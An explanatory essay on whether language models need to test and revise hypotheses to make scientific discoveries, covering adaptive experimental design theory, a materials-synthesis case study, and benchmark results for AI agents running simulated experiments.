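# Training Language Models to Do Science by Iteration: Hypothesis, Simulation, Experiment and Revision

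## What it means to train a model on the scientific method

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes software and solves math problems. Researchers now also use such models to look for new materials, drugs and proofs. Some of these researchers argue that knowledge and reasoning alone, however good, will not lead a model to a discovery. They think the model must also test its ideas, consider the results and try again, and that developers should train it to do this just as they train it to do mathematics.

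### The argument for iteration

Ekin Dogus Cubuk and Liam Fedus founded Periodic Labs, which builds automated laboratories for AI systems, on the view that a model must iterate to make discoveries. Cubuk had led research on materials and chemistry at Google DeepMind. Fedus was one of the creators of ChatGPT and had run post-training, the later stages of a model's training, at OpenAI. They make their case in *Building an AI Physicist* (Midha, Fedus and Cubuk, 2025), a conversation whose full transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Cubuk argues that even the smartest people try many times before they discover anything. Language models may be very clever, he says, but "if they're not iterating science, they won't discover science", and a person alone in a room with no way to test ideas would do no better. He therefore thinks models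 should be taught the method of inquiry itself, which is to calculate, experiment, get a result that is probably wrong or unwelcome, and go on from there. The company's founding statement, which Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* quotes, calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient".

Fedus gives three reasons why reading is not enough, one of which is that published data are noisy. An engineer at the company looked up a single physical property in the literature and found reported values that spanned many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values can at best reproduce the spread. Cubuk says that published values for formation enthalpy, the energy a compound gains or loses as its elements combine, are so noisy that a model trained on them cannot usefully predict the next one. Part of the problem is how people write up their work. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis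 Recipes?* (2026), a benchmark of 240 attempts to make solid materials, notes that published recipes often leave out steps and rarely state how pure the product was.

The second reason is that researchers seldom publish failures. For *Autonomous and dynamic precursor selection for solid-state materials synthesis*, Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues (2023) ran 188 experiments to make the superconductor YBCO, keeping the heating time short to make the task hard. Only 10 gave a pure product. A literature that reports mainly successes would include those 10 and few of the other 178.

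Fedus's third reason is that some questions stay open until somebody acts. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) describe calculations that predict a barium zirconium sulfide nobody has reported, Ba₄ZrS₆, and also predict that a known one, Ba₂ZrS₄, should not be stable. The reaction that decides between the two compounds is calculated to release 18 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, while computed and measured formation energies for sulfides typically differ by 83 meV per atom. Running the reaction in a furnace might settle the question, but more thought about these numbers will not.

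Not all of these reasons show that a model must iterate. Noise and missing failures are faults of the data, and a laboratory could fix both without an iterating model by running one large, planned set of experiments, keeping the failures, and training a model on all the results. Only the third reason requires action, in the form of a test. The argument addresses only briefly whether the tests must be run one after another, with each chosen based on the last.

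In the interview, Midha asked why larger models should not master physics too, since models have improved predictably as developers added data and computing power. Cubuk accepts the trend but questions how quickly it would lead to mastery of physics. Error on tasks unlike the training data also tends to fall as a power law, roughly as *N*^(−α) for an amount of data *N*, but the exponent α may be tiny. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. For example, it would take four times as much if α were 0.5 and about a million times as much if α were 0.05. Cubuk concludes that developers should bring the training data close to the task they care about, which for physics means producing data that do not yet exist.

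AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics, and Fedus has restated the argument in light of this. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports him as saying that even a superintelligent system that had surveyed all human knowledge and run its simulations would be stuck at thinking if it could not test its ideas. A program can check a mathematical proof, but Pires and colleagues point out that verifying the synthesis of a material takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes tests in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. A mathematician can settle a question by examining the argument alone, so if "iteration" means taking in outside evidence, Cubuk and Fedus's claim is limited to empirical science.

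### One material through the cycle

Szymanski and colleagues also wanted to make Na₂Te₃Mo₃O₁₆, an oxide of sodium, tellurium and molybdenum. The method is to mix powders of existing compounds, heat them, and see what forms. They had 23 possible sets of powders and two furnace temperatures, 300 and 400 °C.

The first hypothesis, taken from theory, was that reactions that release more energy tend to run faster. Simulations using density functional theory, a standard approximation for computing the energy of a solid from quantum mechanics, gave the energy that each set of powders would release on forming the target. An algorithm called ARROWS³ then ranked the sets by that energy, largest first. In the experiments, the first four sets produced no detectable target.

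X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays, showed why. At 300 °C another compound, Na₂Mo₂O₇, had formed and used up most of the available energy. The last step from there to the target would have raised the energy by 13 meV per atom. The algorithm then stopped ranking recipes by the energy in the starting powders and instead ranked them by the energy that would remain once the expected intermediate compounds had formed. Every recipe after the sixth experiment gave at least 30% of the target by weight. The sixteenth experiment used a set of powders that avoided the blocking compound and gave 62%. Its final step released only 8 meV per atom, so the researchers suspected that the reaction was slow, held the furnace at temperature for eight hours, and got 94%.

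Here the failures changed the explanation as well as the next recipe, which is what people usually mean by revising a hypothesis. But 23 sets and two temperatures allow only 46 experiments, so a patient chemist could have reached the same result by running them all. The loop saved about two thirds of the work. To argue that the loop ever makes a result possible, one needs more options than anyone could test.

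The programmers of ARROWS³, which is not a language model, wrote the cycle into it. This way of automating science is old. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, starts the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, and its successor Meta-DENDRAL, which learned rules for reading the spectra from examples. Both worked on data that chemists had already collected. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, ran the full cycle: it represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, carried out those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King counts it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Eve, which followed in 2015, applied the same cycle to screening drug compounds,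 with more emphasis on efficient search than on explanation. Cubuk and Fedus propose instead that a general model should learn the cycle through training.

### Agents, rewards and verifiers

A language model alone produces only text. To let it test anything, developers surround it with a scaffold, a program that prompts the model, runs the tools it calls for and returns their results. The model and scaffold together make an agent, and the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations in one run is a trace. Pires and colleagues asked an ordinary commercial agent for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had yet tried in a cell. With access to their database and models, it made 45 tool calls in under four and a half minutes. It first picked SrSnS₂, found that the best route to it released only 6 meV per atom, judged that the product would come out disordered, and moved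 on to Sr₂ZnP₂. With web search alone, the same model ran five searches and after a minute proposed a sulfide that the literature already discusses. Only the tools and data available to the model differed, but each answer comes from a single run, so these are illustrations.

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The verifier is whatever decides the reward. Fedus explains that the first ChatGPT's verifier was a second model that had learned which of two answers people preferred. It rewarded friendliness but could not distinguish correct mathematics from incorrect. Later verifiers compared a result with a known answer or ran a program's tests. Periodic Labs wants to use laboratory measurements as the verifier. In expert iteration,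 a simpler relative of reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly train a model on whichever of its own attempts the verifier accepts.

The choice of what to reward matters a good deal when training a model for inquiry. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess receives full reward, while a careful run that rules out a false hypothesis may receive none. A process reward scores individual steps, but someone has to specify what makes a step good. The training loop is also distinct from the loop an agent follows while working. Reinforcement learning repeats attempts in order to change the model, whereas a working agent repeats them in order to solve its current problem, and its model may remain unchanged.

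### Five grades of system, and what counts as a discovery

King sorts scientific AI by how much of the research it carries out, from assistants under close human direction to integrated "AI Scientists". Sorting systems by the evidence they receive while they work is more useful for understanding iteration.

1. One answer: the model reads the question and writes a proposal.
2. Many independent answers with a selector, or best-of-N: the model writes N proposals, none informed by another, and the selector keeps the one that scores highest.
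3. Long reasoning: the model criticises and rewrites its own draft, perhaps for hours, without evidence from outside.
4. Iteration against computation: the model runs a simulation, a program or a proof checker and chooses its next action in the light of the result.
5. Iteration against physical experiment: the result comes from a measurement. In the system of Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, agents run automated synthesis equipment and keep a written account of the process, which they revise as data come in.

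The first three are single-pass systems. Best-of-N is one of them because the scores never go back to the model, even when its selector is a simulation or a laboratory. This makes it the natural comparison for iteration. If a hundred independent proposals, all tested, do as well as a hundred made one after another using earlier results, then the benefit comes from testing rather than feedback. Web search is a borderline case because it brings in outside text, but only from the published record, whose noise and gaps prompted this argument. An agent with no other tool therefore belongs with the single-pass systems.

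When a model tests its hypotheses only by computation, its conclusions can be no better than the computation. In a follow-up exchange, the agent of Pires and colleagues chose Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅, kept a related compound as a backup, and asked for a more accurate calculation before any laboratory work. The researchers later ran that calculation and found that the preferred compound was unsuitable for a solar cell and the backup was the better candidate. Cubuk told Physics Today, in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), that for solid-state physics "theory and simulations are not enough".

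People also use the word "discovery" for very different achievements. In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) screened 2.4 million crystals with an agent and obtained 68,000 candidate superconductors. They then made and measured four new ones, with transition temperatures between 2.5 and 6.5 kelvin. The top model on the leaderboard of Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* has 4.0 computational discoveries per run, but only one material with a plausible synthesis route. The word is best reserved here for a new finding that has passed the accepted test of its field: a proof in mathematics, a measured gain for an algorithm, or a synthesized and measured sample for a material. By that standard, Li and colleagues have made four discoveries, and their other candidates are hypotheses. A model that recovers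 a law its examiners already know has shown skill but has not made a discovery. If a model proposes something in one pass and a laboratory later confirms it, the discovery is still a single-pass one, however much testing followed.

### Three claims

Cubuk and Fedus conflate three independent claims. The first is that discovery needs iteration. One confirmed single-pass discovery in an empirical science is enough to refute this claim if it is taken literally. A milder version is that an iterating agent makes more discoveries than best-of-N with the same number of tests, or makes them sooner. The sodium–tellurium–molybdenum oxide fits the milder version much better than the literal one.

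Another claim is that current models iterate badly. After working on tests of the leading models at Stanford, Midha (2025) called them "objectively terrible at scientific analysis" in *Investing in Periodic Labs*. But Midha's firm led Periodic Labs' $300 million funding round, and the judgment applies to the models of 2025. In runs by Pires and colleagues, an off-the-shelf model dropped weak candidates for stated reasons once it had data to check them against, but some studies of traces find that agents pass over evidence that contradicts them. A fair test has to distinguish a model that cannot use results from one that lacked the tools to get them.

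The last claim, that training can instil good iteration, does not follow from the other two. A model may be poor at revising its ideas and stay poor after any amount of reinforcement learning. A rising score is weak evidence that iteration has improved, because training on one kind of material also teaches facts about that material, and those facts alone could raise the score. Stronger evidence would be transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of task that were not in the training. Fedus treats transfer as an open question even for Periodic Labs, suggesting that what a system learns from superconductors might carry over to magnets but much less well to fluid flow.

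## When seeing one result before choosing the next experiment helps

Cubuk and Fedus argue that a model must test its ideas, but a laboratory can run many tests at once and read the results afterwards. Statisticians and computer scientists have long studied when it helps to see one result before choosing the next experiment. Whether it helps depends mostly on what the available experiments can distinguish.

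### Discovery as a search problem

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) defines discovery formally, in a way that covers most of the cases below. One hypothesis in a set of candidates is true. An experiment *x* gives a result *y*, with probabilities that depend on the true hypothesis. The investigator can run *B* experiments and follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next experiment based on everything observed so far. After the last experiment, the investigator names a hypothesis. A good policy makes the expected error of that answer small.

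A fixed design is simply a policy that ignores the results. The best adaptive design therefore never needs more experiments than the best fixed one, and the only question is how many it saves. (It may well need more time, since ten furnace runs in a row take ten times as long as ten runs side by side.)

To choose well, a policy needs some measure of what an experiment is worth before anyone runs it. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed one in 1956, building on Claude Shannon's theory of information. Lindley was thinking of experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures uncertainty in bits: it is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and 2 when four are equally likely. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

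EIG(*x*) = H(*θ*) − Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) · H(*θ* | *y*, *x*)

Here *θ* stands for the unknown hypothesis, and the sum runs over the possible results *y*.

Suppose one of four samples is contaminated and each is equally likely to be the one, so the entropy is 2 bits. Testing one sample has a 1/4 chance of finding the contaminated one, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise the test is negative and three possibilities remain, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is about 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.81 bits. Mixing two samples and testing the mixture leaves two possibilities whether the result is positive or negative, so the gain is 1 bit. If the test is wrong one time in ten, the expected gain from testing the mixture falls to about 0.53 bits.

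In the adaptive version, the investigator updates the probabilities after each result and then picks the experiment with the largest gain under the updated probabilities. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) review this approach in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* and write that it usually works better than fixing all the experiments beforehand. They also warn that its performance depends on how closely the investigator's model of the experiment matches reality, and that a rule of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate model.

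### A threshold and a contaminated sample

Suppose a material changes colour above some unknown temperature, and a furnace has 1,023 settings in increasing order. The change may begin at any of the settings or at none of them, which makes 1,024 hypotheses. An adaptive investigator tries the 512th setting first. Either result leaves 512 hypotheses, the next test leaves 256, and after ten tests in total only one remains.

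A fixed design must include all 1,023 settings to guarantee an answer. If it omits the 400th, for example, it can't distinguish a change that begins at the 400th from one that begins at the 401st, because every other test gives the same result in both cases. Golovin and Krause (2010) prove in *Adaptive Submodularity* that testing *n* settings in any fixed order takes at least *n*/8 tests on average, or about 128 here, even if testing stops as soon as the answer is clear. The adaptive search takes about log₂ *n* tests, or about 10 here.

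A laboratory could also use a design between these two. It could run 31 evenly spaced settings together, see which block of 32 hypotheses contains the answer, and then run the 31 settings that separate the hypotheses in that block. That makes 62 tests in two rounds, so looking at the results once before choosing the remaining tests achieves most of the reduction in tests. With five rounds of three tests, the laboratory would need 15 in total.

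Suppose that exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated, and that the test is sensitive enough to detect the contamination in a mixture. Successive halving finds the sample in five tests by mixing 16 samples, then 8 from whichever half contains it, and so on. A fixed design also needs only five. The samples are numbered from 0 to 31 in binary, and each pool contains the samples with a 1 in one particular digit. Sample 19 is 10011, so if it is contaminated, the first, fourth and fifth pools are positive and the other two are negative. Reading each positive as 1 and each negative as 0 gives the contaminated sample's number. No design of either kind can guarantee success with four tests, because four yes-or-no results have only 16 patterns.

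Both problems have a hidden answer, yes-or-no tests and an adaptive solution that halves the candidates each time, but they differ in which tests are possible. An investigator can mix any group of samples, and so can plan five tests in advance that each halve the candidates whatever the other results are. A furnace setting can only split the ordered list at one point, so the best second setting depends on the first result and is near either the 256th or the 768th place on the list.

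If the investigator cannot mix samples and must test them one at a time, the search may take 31 tests. Each result shows whether to stop but doesn't help in choosing the next sample, because a negative result leaves all the remaining samples equally suspect.

### What decides the size of the saving

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label. Asking for a label corresponds to running an experiment, so results about labels also apply to experiments. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta shows that choosing adaptively can reduce the number of labels needed exponentially, as with the threshold, or not at all. His example of no reduction uses hypotheses in which exactly *d* of *m* items are positive, like *d* contaminated samples among *m* that must be tested one at a time. Every strategy then needs at least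 *m*/8 tests on average, and the order of testing does not matter.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that the saving can also depend on which hypothesis is true. In a furnace version of one of his examples, a compound forms only within a window of temperatures whose edges are unknown. If the window is at least 100 settings wide, at least one of ten tests spaced 100 apart must hit it, and a binary search for each edge takes seven more, for 24 tests in all. A fixed design would still have to test every setting to locate both edges exactly. But if the window is a single setting wide, even an adaptive search may have to try nearly all of them, because each failure rules out only one setting.

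Much of materials synthesis looks like the narrow window because most recipes fail. Whether feedback helps before the first success depends on how much a failure reveals. In the sodium–tellurium–molybdenum case, knowing only that the first four recipes had failed would have helped little. The algorithm could reorder the remaining recipes only because X-ray diffraction had identified the blocking compound.

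When adaptive choice does help, a simple rule gets much of the benefit. Dasgupta's greedy rule is to choose the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly by probability at each step, which for noiseless yes-or-no experiments is the same as maximising expected information gain. He proves that if the hypotheses start out equally likely, the rule needs on average at most 4 ln |*H*| times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is 28 for 1,024 hypotheses. The rule can go wrong because it ignores how one answer changes the value of later questions. Dasgupta gives a case with very unequal starting probabilities in which the best strategy needs fewer than three questions on average and the greedy rule needs at least *n*/2, where *n* grows with the number of hypotheses.

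Golovin and Krause identify a general condition under which looking one step ahead is good enough. They call a problem adaptive submodular if it has a form of diminishing returns, where the expected benefit of an experiment never grows as results from other experiments come in. The greedy policy always picks the experiment with the largest expected immediate benefit. If the problem is adaptive submodular and no result ever lowers the expected value of what one already has, this policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best adaptive policy would achieve with the same number of experiments. Ruling out hypotheses is adaptive submodular when they start out equally likely. Other aims are not, because an experiment can make later ones more useful. For example, a calibration run rules out no hypothesis by itself but improves every later measurement. For problems that are not adaptive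 submodular, Golovin and Krause prove that no fast algorithm can come close to the best policy in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

They also cite a result by Asadpour and colleagues on placing sensors that may fail independently of one another. The best fixed plan achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive one, which limits how much feedback can add. This is compatible with the enormous gap in the threshold problem because the sensor result concerns the value obtained from a given budget, while the gap concerns the number of tests needed to finish the job. The threshold problem itself shows the same difference. Ten evenly spaced tests, fixed in advance, rule out about 91% of the hypotheses on average, and ten adaptive tests rule out all but one, so feedback hardly matters by that measure. If only the exact answer counts, the fixed design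 needs a hundred times as many tests. A benchmark that gives credit for partial knowledge can therefore show a much smaller benefit from iteration than one that requires the exact law, even with the same agents and experiments.

These results mostly assume that every test result is correct. In binary search, one wrong result eliminates the half that contains the answer. If each test has a 5% chance of error, all ten results are right only 60% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises this to 93% and takes 30 tests, still far fewer than 1,023. Repetition works only if the errors are independent. Golovin and Krause distinguish this case from persistent noise, where repeating a test always gives the same wrong answer, as might happen with a miscalibrated thermometer. Algorithms with guarantees exist for persistent noise too, but they cannot rely on repeating a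 measurement.

A more serious assumption is that the list of hypotheses includes the true one from the start. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, relax this assumption by letting an agent propose or revise hypotheses as well as run experiments. They also point out that a change of belief is not by itself progress. Expected information gain averages only over hypotheses already listed, so it cannot value a surprise that leads someone to a new idea. The theorems probably understate the case for iteration when the true hypothesis is not on the list, because a fixed design drawn up before anyone thought of it may not include the experiment that would test it.

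### What observation alone cannot settle

Whether to plan all the experiments in advance or choose each one after seeing earlier results is a separate question from whether to intervene or only observe. For example, suppose two quantities, A and B, rise and fall together. The same pattern appears whether A causes B or B causes A, and more observations of the same kind will not show which is true.

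With three variables, observation can sometimes show which way causation runs. If A and C both cause B, A and C are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same value of B. This pattern shows the direction of both arrows. But the chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C, and the fork A ← B → C all make A and C related until one holds B constant. Statisticians call such structures Markov equivalent. A model given only passive records, however many, cannot use the pattern of dependence to choose among the three.

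An intervention can show which of two variables influences the other. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers experiments that set a variable at random, which removes the influence of its usual causes. If B still varies with A when A is random, then A influences B. If it does not, either B influences A and the randomisation has hidden this, or there is no direct link. Deciding between these takes another experiment or passive observation.

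They then ask how many experiments are enough to find the whole structure among *N* variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, *N* − 1 are enough, and in the worst case no adaptive strategy can do better. If an experiment can randomise many variables at once, log₂ *N* + 1 are enough, which for 32 variables means 6 experiments instead of 31. As with the contaminated sample, each variable gets a binary number, and each experiment takes a different digit and randomises the variables with a 1 there. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them and not the other. The last experiment is passive observation, which shows which pairs are linked at all.

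The investigator can write down that whole plan in advance, so causal discovery may require intervention without requiring a closed loop, at least in the worst case. Eberhardt and colleagues note that when few of the variables are linked, an investigator can find out early which links are absent and use that knowledge, so adaptive choice can still save experiments. All these counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback between variables, and enough data in each experiment to detect the dependences without error, conditions that few laboratories meet.

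### Whether a model can learn to experiment by reading

Language models learn from text that includes many accounts of experiments. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that imitating such accounts produces a good experimenter. In its simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, without being told what the expert knew, correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

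When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random because it has no information about where the prize is. It then treats its own pick as though the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, though the true probability is one half. In the notation of causal inference, the model computes *P*(prize | *a*) = 1 when it should compute *P*(prize | do(*a*)) = 1/2. The "do" marks *a* as the model's own action, which carries no information about what the expert knew.

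The mistake can persist even when results come in. Ortega and colleagues also simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. These numbers imply that when an imitator plays machine 3 and loses, the loss should cut the odds that machine 3, rather than a given rival, is the best to a third (0.25/0.75). But the imitator also counts its own choice as an expert's choice, which multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together these double the odds, so the imitator grows more confident in the machine each time it fails. In one of three runs, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. In three runs where the model did not count its own choices as evidence, it settled on machine 1 every time.

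The paper's remedy is to have the model act during training while an expert shows, at each step, what they would have done. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, however many there are, because they leave out what the expert knew. Scientific papers seem to have this problem. A methods section gives the furnace temperature that worked, but the researchers may have chosen it after failures they left out. A model trained to continue such text could learn that the temperature in a recipe is the right one, even when the model itself supplied it. The problem disappears if the record contains everything that guided the expert, and it is small if the observations reveal most of it.

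Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) base their reply on such a case in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their expert starts out ignorant, experiments where the learner can see, and then uses what it has found. The learner can copy the experiments as a routine. After running the routine on a new system, it has the results the expert would act on, so none of the expert's reasons are hidden from it. The learner must be able to intervene on the new system, but it need not have intervened during training.

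They tested this on small simulated systems of five variables, with new causal links in every episode. The training records showed an expert that intervened on each variable in turn, was told which variable to raise, and then chose the best action. In these records variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the test intervening on D was the main way to raise E. A network trained only to imitate the records still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or following correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to intervene once on each of those five and on no others, even for sets of five it had never seen together.

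In another task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent had to work out which feature determined the reward. It could alter an object to make it unique in one feature, pick it up, and see whether a reward followed. After three such trials it had to choose among new objects. Agents learned this from records too, and learned it more readily when they were also trained to predict a sentence explaining each result. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which the reward always depended on one of two features, and in the test it depended on the third. The model generalised to the new feature, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had chosen examples that worked well on the two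 familiar features, and the model picked from a list of actions rather than inventing its own.

This is good evidence against the view that a system trained on records can never learn to experiment, but weaker evidence about adaptive design. In the five-variable task, the expert works through the variables in a fixed order, and in the ten-variable task, the choice of experiments depends on a cue given at the start. In the puzzle, three trials are enough to try all three features. The learners adapt how they use the results, but none of these tasks requires them to choose an experiment based on the result of the last one, as the search for a threshold does. Lampinen and colleagues stress that their systems are small and have no feedback loops, and they expect models with some active training to learn more robust strategies.

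There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Ortega and colleagues explain that in standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns about the task only from the results of its actions and does not treat the actions themselves as evidence about a hidden expert. Developers now routinely add reinforcement learning after a model has learned from text, so the slot-machine result is a warning about pure imitation and does not show that today's models must fail the same way.

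## Experiments in simulated worlds: do agents need the loop, and can they use it?

The theory of adaptive design describes ideal investigators. To compare language models with them, researchers write programs that simulate a small world with a hidden rule, and let an agent experiment in it. If the researchers invented the rule, the agent cannot recall it from its training data. The program also counts every experiment and contains the right answer, which nobody has for an open question in a real laboratory.

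Inventing a rule is not enough to make a good test. An agent may score well by giving the most common answer or by following a fixed procedure, such as always measuring at the two ends of the allowed range. The world may also be so simple that almost any set of measurements reveals the rule, so choosing measurements well does not improve the score.

### Which problems require a choice of experiments

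To exclude such shortcuts, *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) screened each difficulty level before including it in a suite of simulated worlds. The suite has 27 families of problems. Some are classic puzzles, such as finding a counterfeit coin with a balance. Others imitate laboratory work, such as finding a fault in a circuit, and ten run on physics or chemistry simulators. The agent sees the objective, the permitted experiments, the budget and the complete scoring rule. It runs experiments one at a time, then commits to an answer, which a program marks right or wrong.

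The screening, which Lorup calls a calibration gate, used scripted programs rather than language models. One of them, the oracle, keeps every hypothesis that fits the results so far, picks the experiment that splits them best, and answers when only one is left. This is close to the greedy rule that Dasgupta analysed. A level passed if, on 64 trial cases, the oracle succeeded at least 75% of the time, the strongest program that did not reason from the results succeeded at most 25% of the time, and programs following particular shortcuts succeeded at most 35% of the time. All 178 levels in the suite passed.

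The gate makes it hard to score well without reasoning from evidence, but the reasoning might work just as well on experiments the agent didn't choose. Lorup tested this with a program that runs every allowed experiment in a fixed order and then analyses the results exactly as the oracle would. In mechanism discrimination, where the agent must tell rival mechanisms apart, the program solved 98–100% of the trial cases at the suite's basic levels. It solved only 2–28% in rule induction, where the agent must find a hidden rule about triples of numbers by asking whether particular triples obey it. Testing all 1,000 triples would settle any rule, so presumably the budget runs out first. Other families fall in between, such as working out a reaction network, at 45–56%.

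Whether an agent needs to choose its experiments varies from problem to problem, even within one suite. The fixed order fails on rule induction, but this doesn't show that rule induction needs a closed loop, because a cleverer plan made in advance might do better. In the easiest group-testing level, for example, the agent must find one contaminated sample among 32 with five pooled tests. Lorup describes this level as leaving room only for successive halving, but the fixed design based on binary numbers also solves it. The gap between the oracle and the fixed order shows how much the choice of experiments matters, and it is an upper bound on the benefit of choosing each experiment after seeing earlier results.

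### Stronger models and longer campaigns

Lorup ran several models on the same 84 cases from the suite's harder tier. Half the cases are single questions. The rest are campaigns, in which the agent answers three, five, or at least eight questions about one hidden system with one shared budget of experiments. Every answer is final, later questions depend on earlier ones, and the agent succeeds only if all its answers are right. The table shows how many cases each model solved.

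| System | Single questions (42) | Three stages (14) | Five stages (14) | Eight or more stages (14) | All (84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 38 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, up to 393,216 tokens per call | 29 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, up to 16,384 tokens per call | 19 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

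GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, nearly matched the oracle on single questions. Each family has only one case per level, so small gaps mean little, but the result still counts against the broad claim that current models iterate badly. When the problem states the possible kinds of answer and all the results stay in view, a strong model experiments about as well as a program written for the task.

The two rows for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast and cheap model, come from the same model with the same experiment budget. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so a limit on them restricts how long it can reason before each action. With the larger limit and the model's highest effort setting, it solved 57 cases instead of 32. Under the smaller limit it ran out of tokens on 27% of its decisions in the harder tier. At the basic levels it solved 58% of cases overall but 93% of those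 it finished, because most of the other attempts ended with its reasoning cut off before it had chosen an action. Someone who saw only the 58% might conclude that the model was bad at interpreting experiments. (Lorup also tuned the harder tier so that Flash, under the smaller limit, would fail most of the top levels, so its low score there is partly by design.)

The number of experiments explains much less, and it is a poor measure of how well an agent iterates. Over the 680 harder cases that both models attempted, Flash under the smaller limit succeeded 3.9 times as often as Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that Lorup ran locally. Yet on the easiest of the harder single questions Flash ran 6.3 experiments on average and Qwen 5.8, and in five-stage campaigns they ran 18.9 and 16.4. Lorup attributes the difference in success mostly to what each model infers from comparable evidence. That is plausible,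 but the two models' experiments may not have been equally informative, and Qwen was limited to 4,096 tokens of reasoning per decision and used nearly all of them.

Even GPT-6.1 Sol fell well short on the longest campaigns, solving 8 of 14 against the oracle's 13. Some decline is expected as campaigns get longer, since an agent that gets each stage right 85% of the time, independently, will get eight in a row right only 27% of the time. But in these campaigns the agent also sees only its recent results and has to use a notebook to keep older ones. Flash, under the smaller limit, solved every three-stage group-testing campaign and 96% of the five-stage ones, but only 6% of the eight-stage ones, where older results are hidden.

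Lorup also ran trial campaigns outside the main suite. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 2 of 8 counterfeit-coin campaigns with 13 batches of coins and 1 of 8 with 20 batches, while the oracle solved all 16. Making a single question more complicated had hardly any effect. When one or two of the pooled tests gave false results, the model still solved 7 or 8 of 8 cases in each version, and it designed pools that tolerated the errors without using any software tool. In an audit of 32 failures in long campaigns, the model had used up its experiment budget every time, and in 29 cases it had left space in its notebook. It then used experiments to rediscover facts it had already established, or answered late questions from early measurements it had recorded too loosely.

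This is more a failure to plan ahead than a failure to draw conclusions. It also depends on a restriction Lorup imposed. A scaffold that saved every reading to a file would remove much of the difficulty, though the agent would still have to find the right one.

### Altered laws of physics

Lorup's puzzles mostly have a well-defined set of possible answers. In NewtonBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2026, the agent has to find a formula instead. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark as 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each of which changes a known law while keeping the units consistent. For example, gravity might fall off with a different power of distance. The agent then sets the two masses and the distance, reads off the force, and tries to recover the law. Its formula counts as correct only if it is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law. In the harder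 versions, the law operates inside a larger system, so the agent has to work it out from less direct measurements.

The most recent scores come from Yu and colleagues, who tested three smaller models in November 2026. In a plain loop of reasoning and acting, Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered 66.5% of the laws, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 46.6% and Gemini-3.7-Flash 37.7%. Scores fell steeply as the tasks got harder. Muse-Glimmer recovered 94.4% of the easy laws when they stood alone, but 12.5% of the hard ones inside complex systems. According to Lorup, only two models exceeded 6% in that hardest setting in the benchmark's original tests. All three of the models Yu and colleagues tested are weaker than the best available, so these figures probably understate what an agent can now do.

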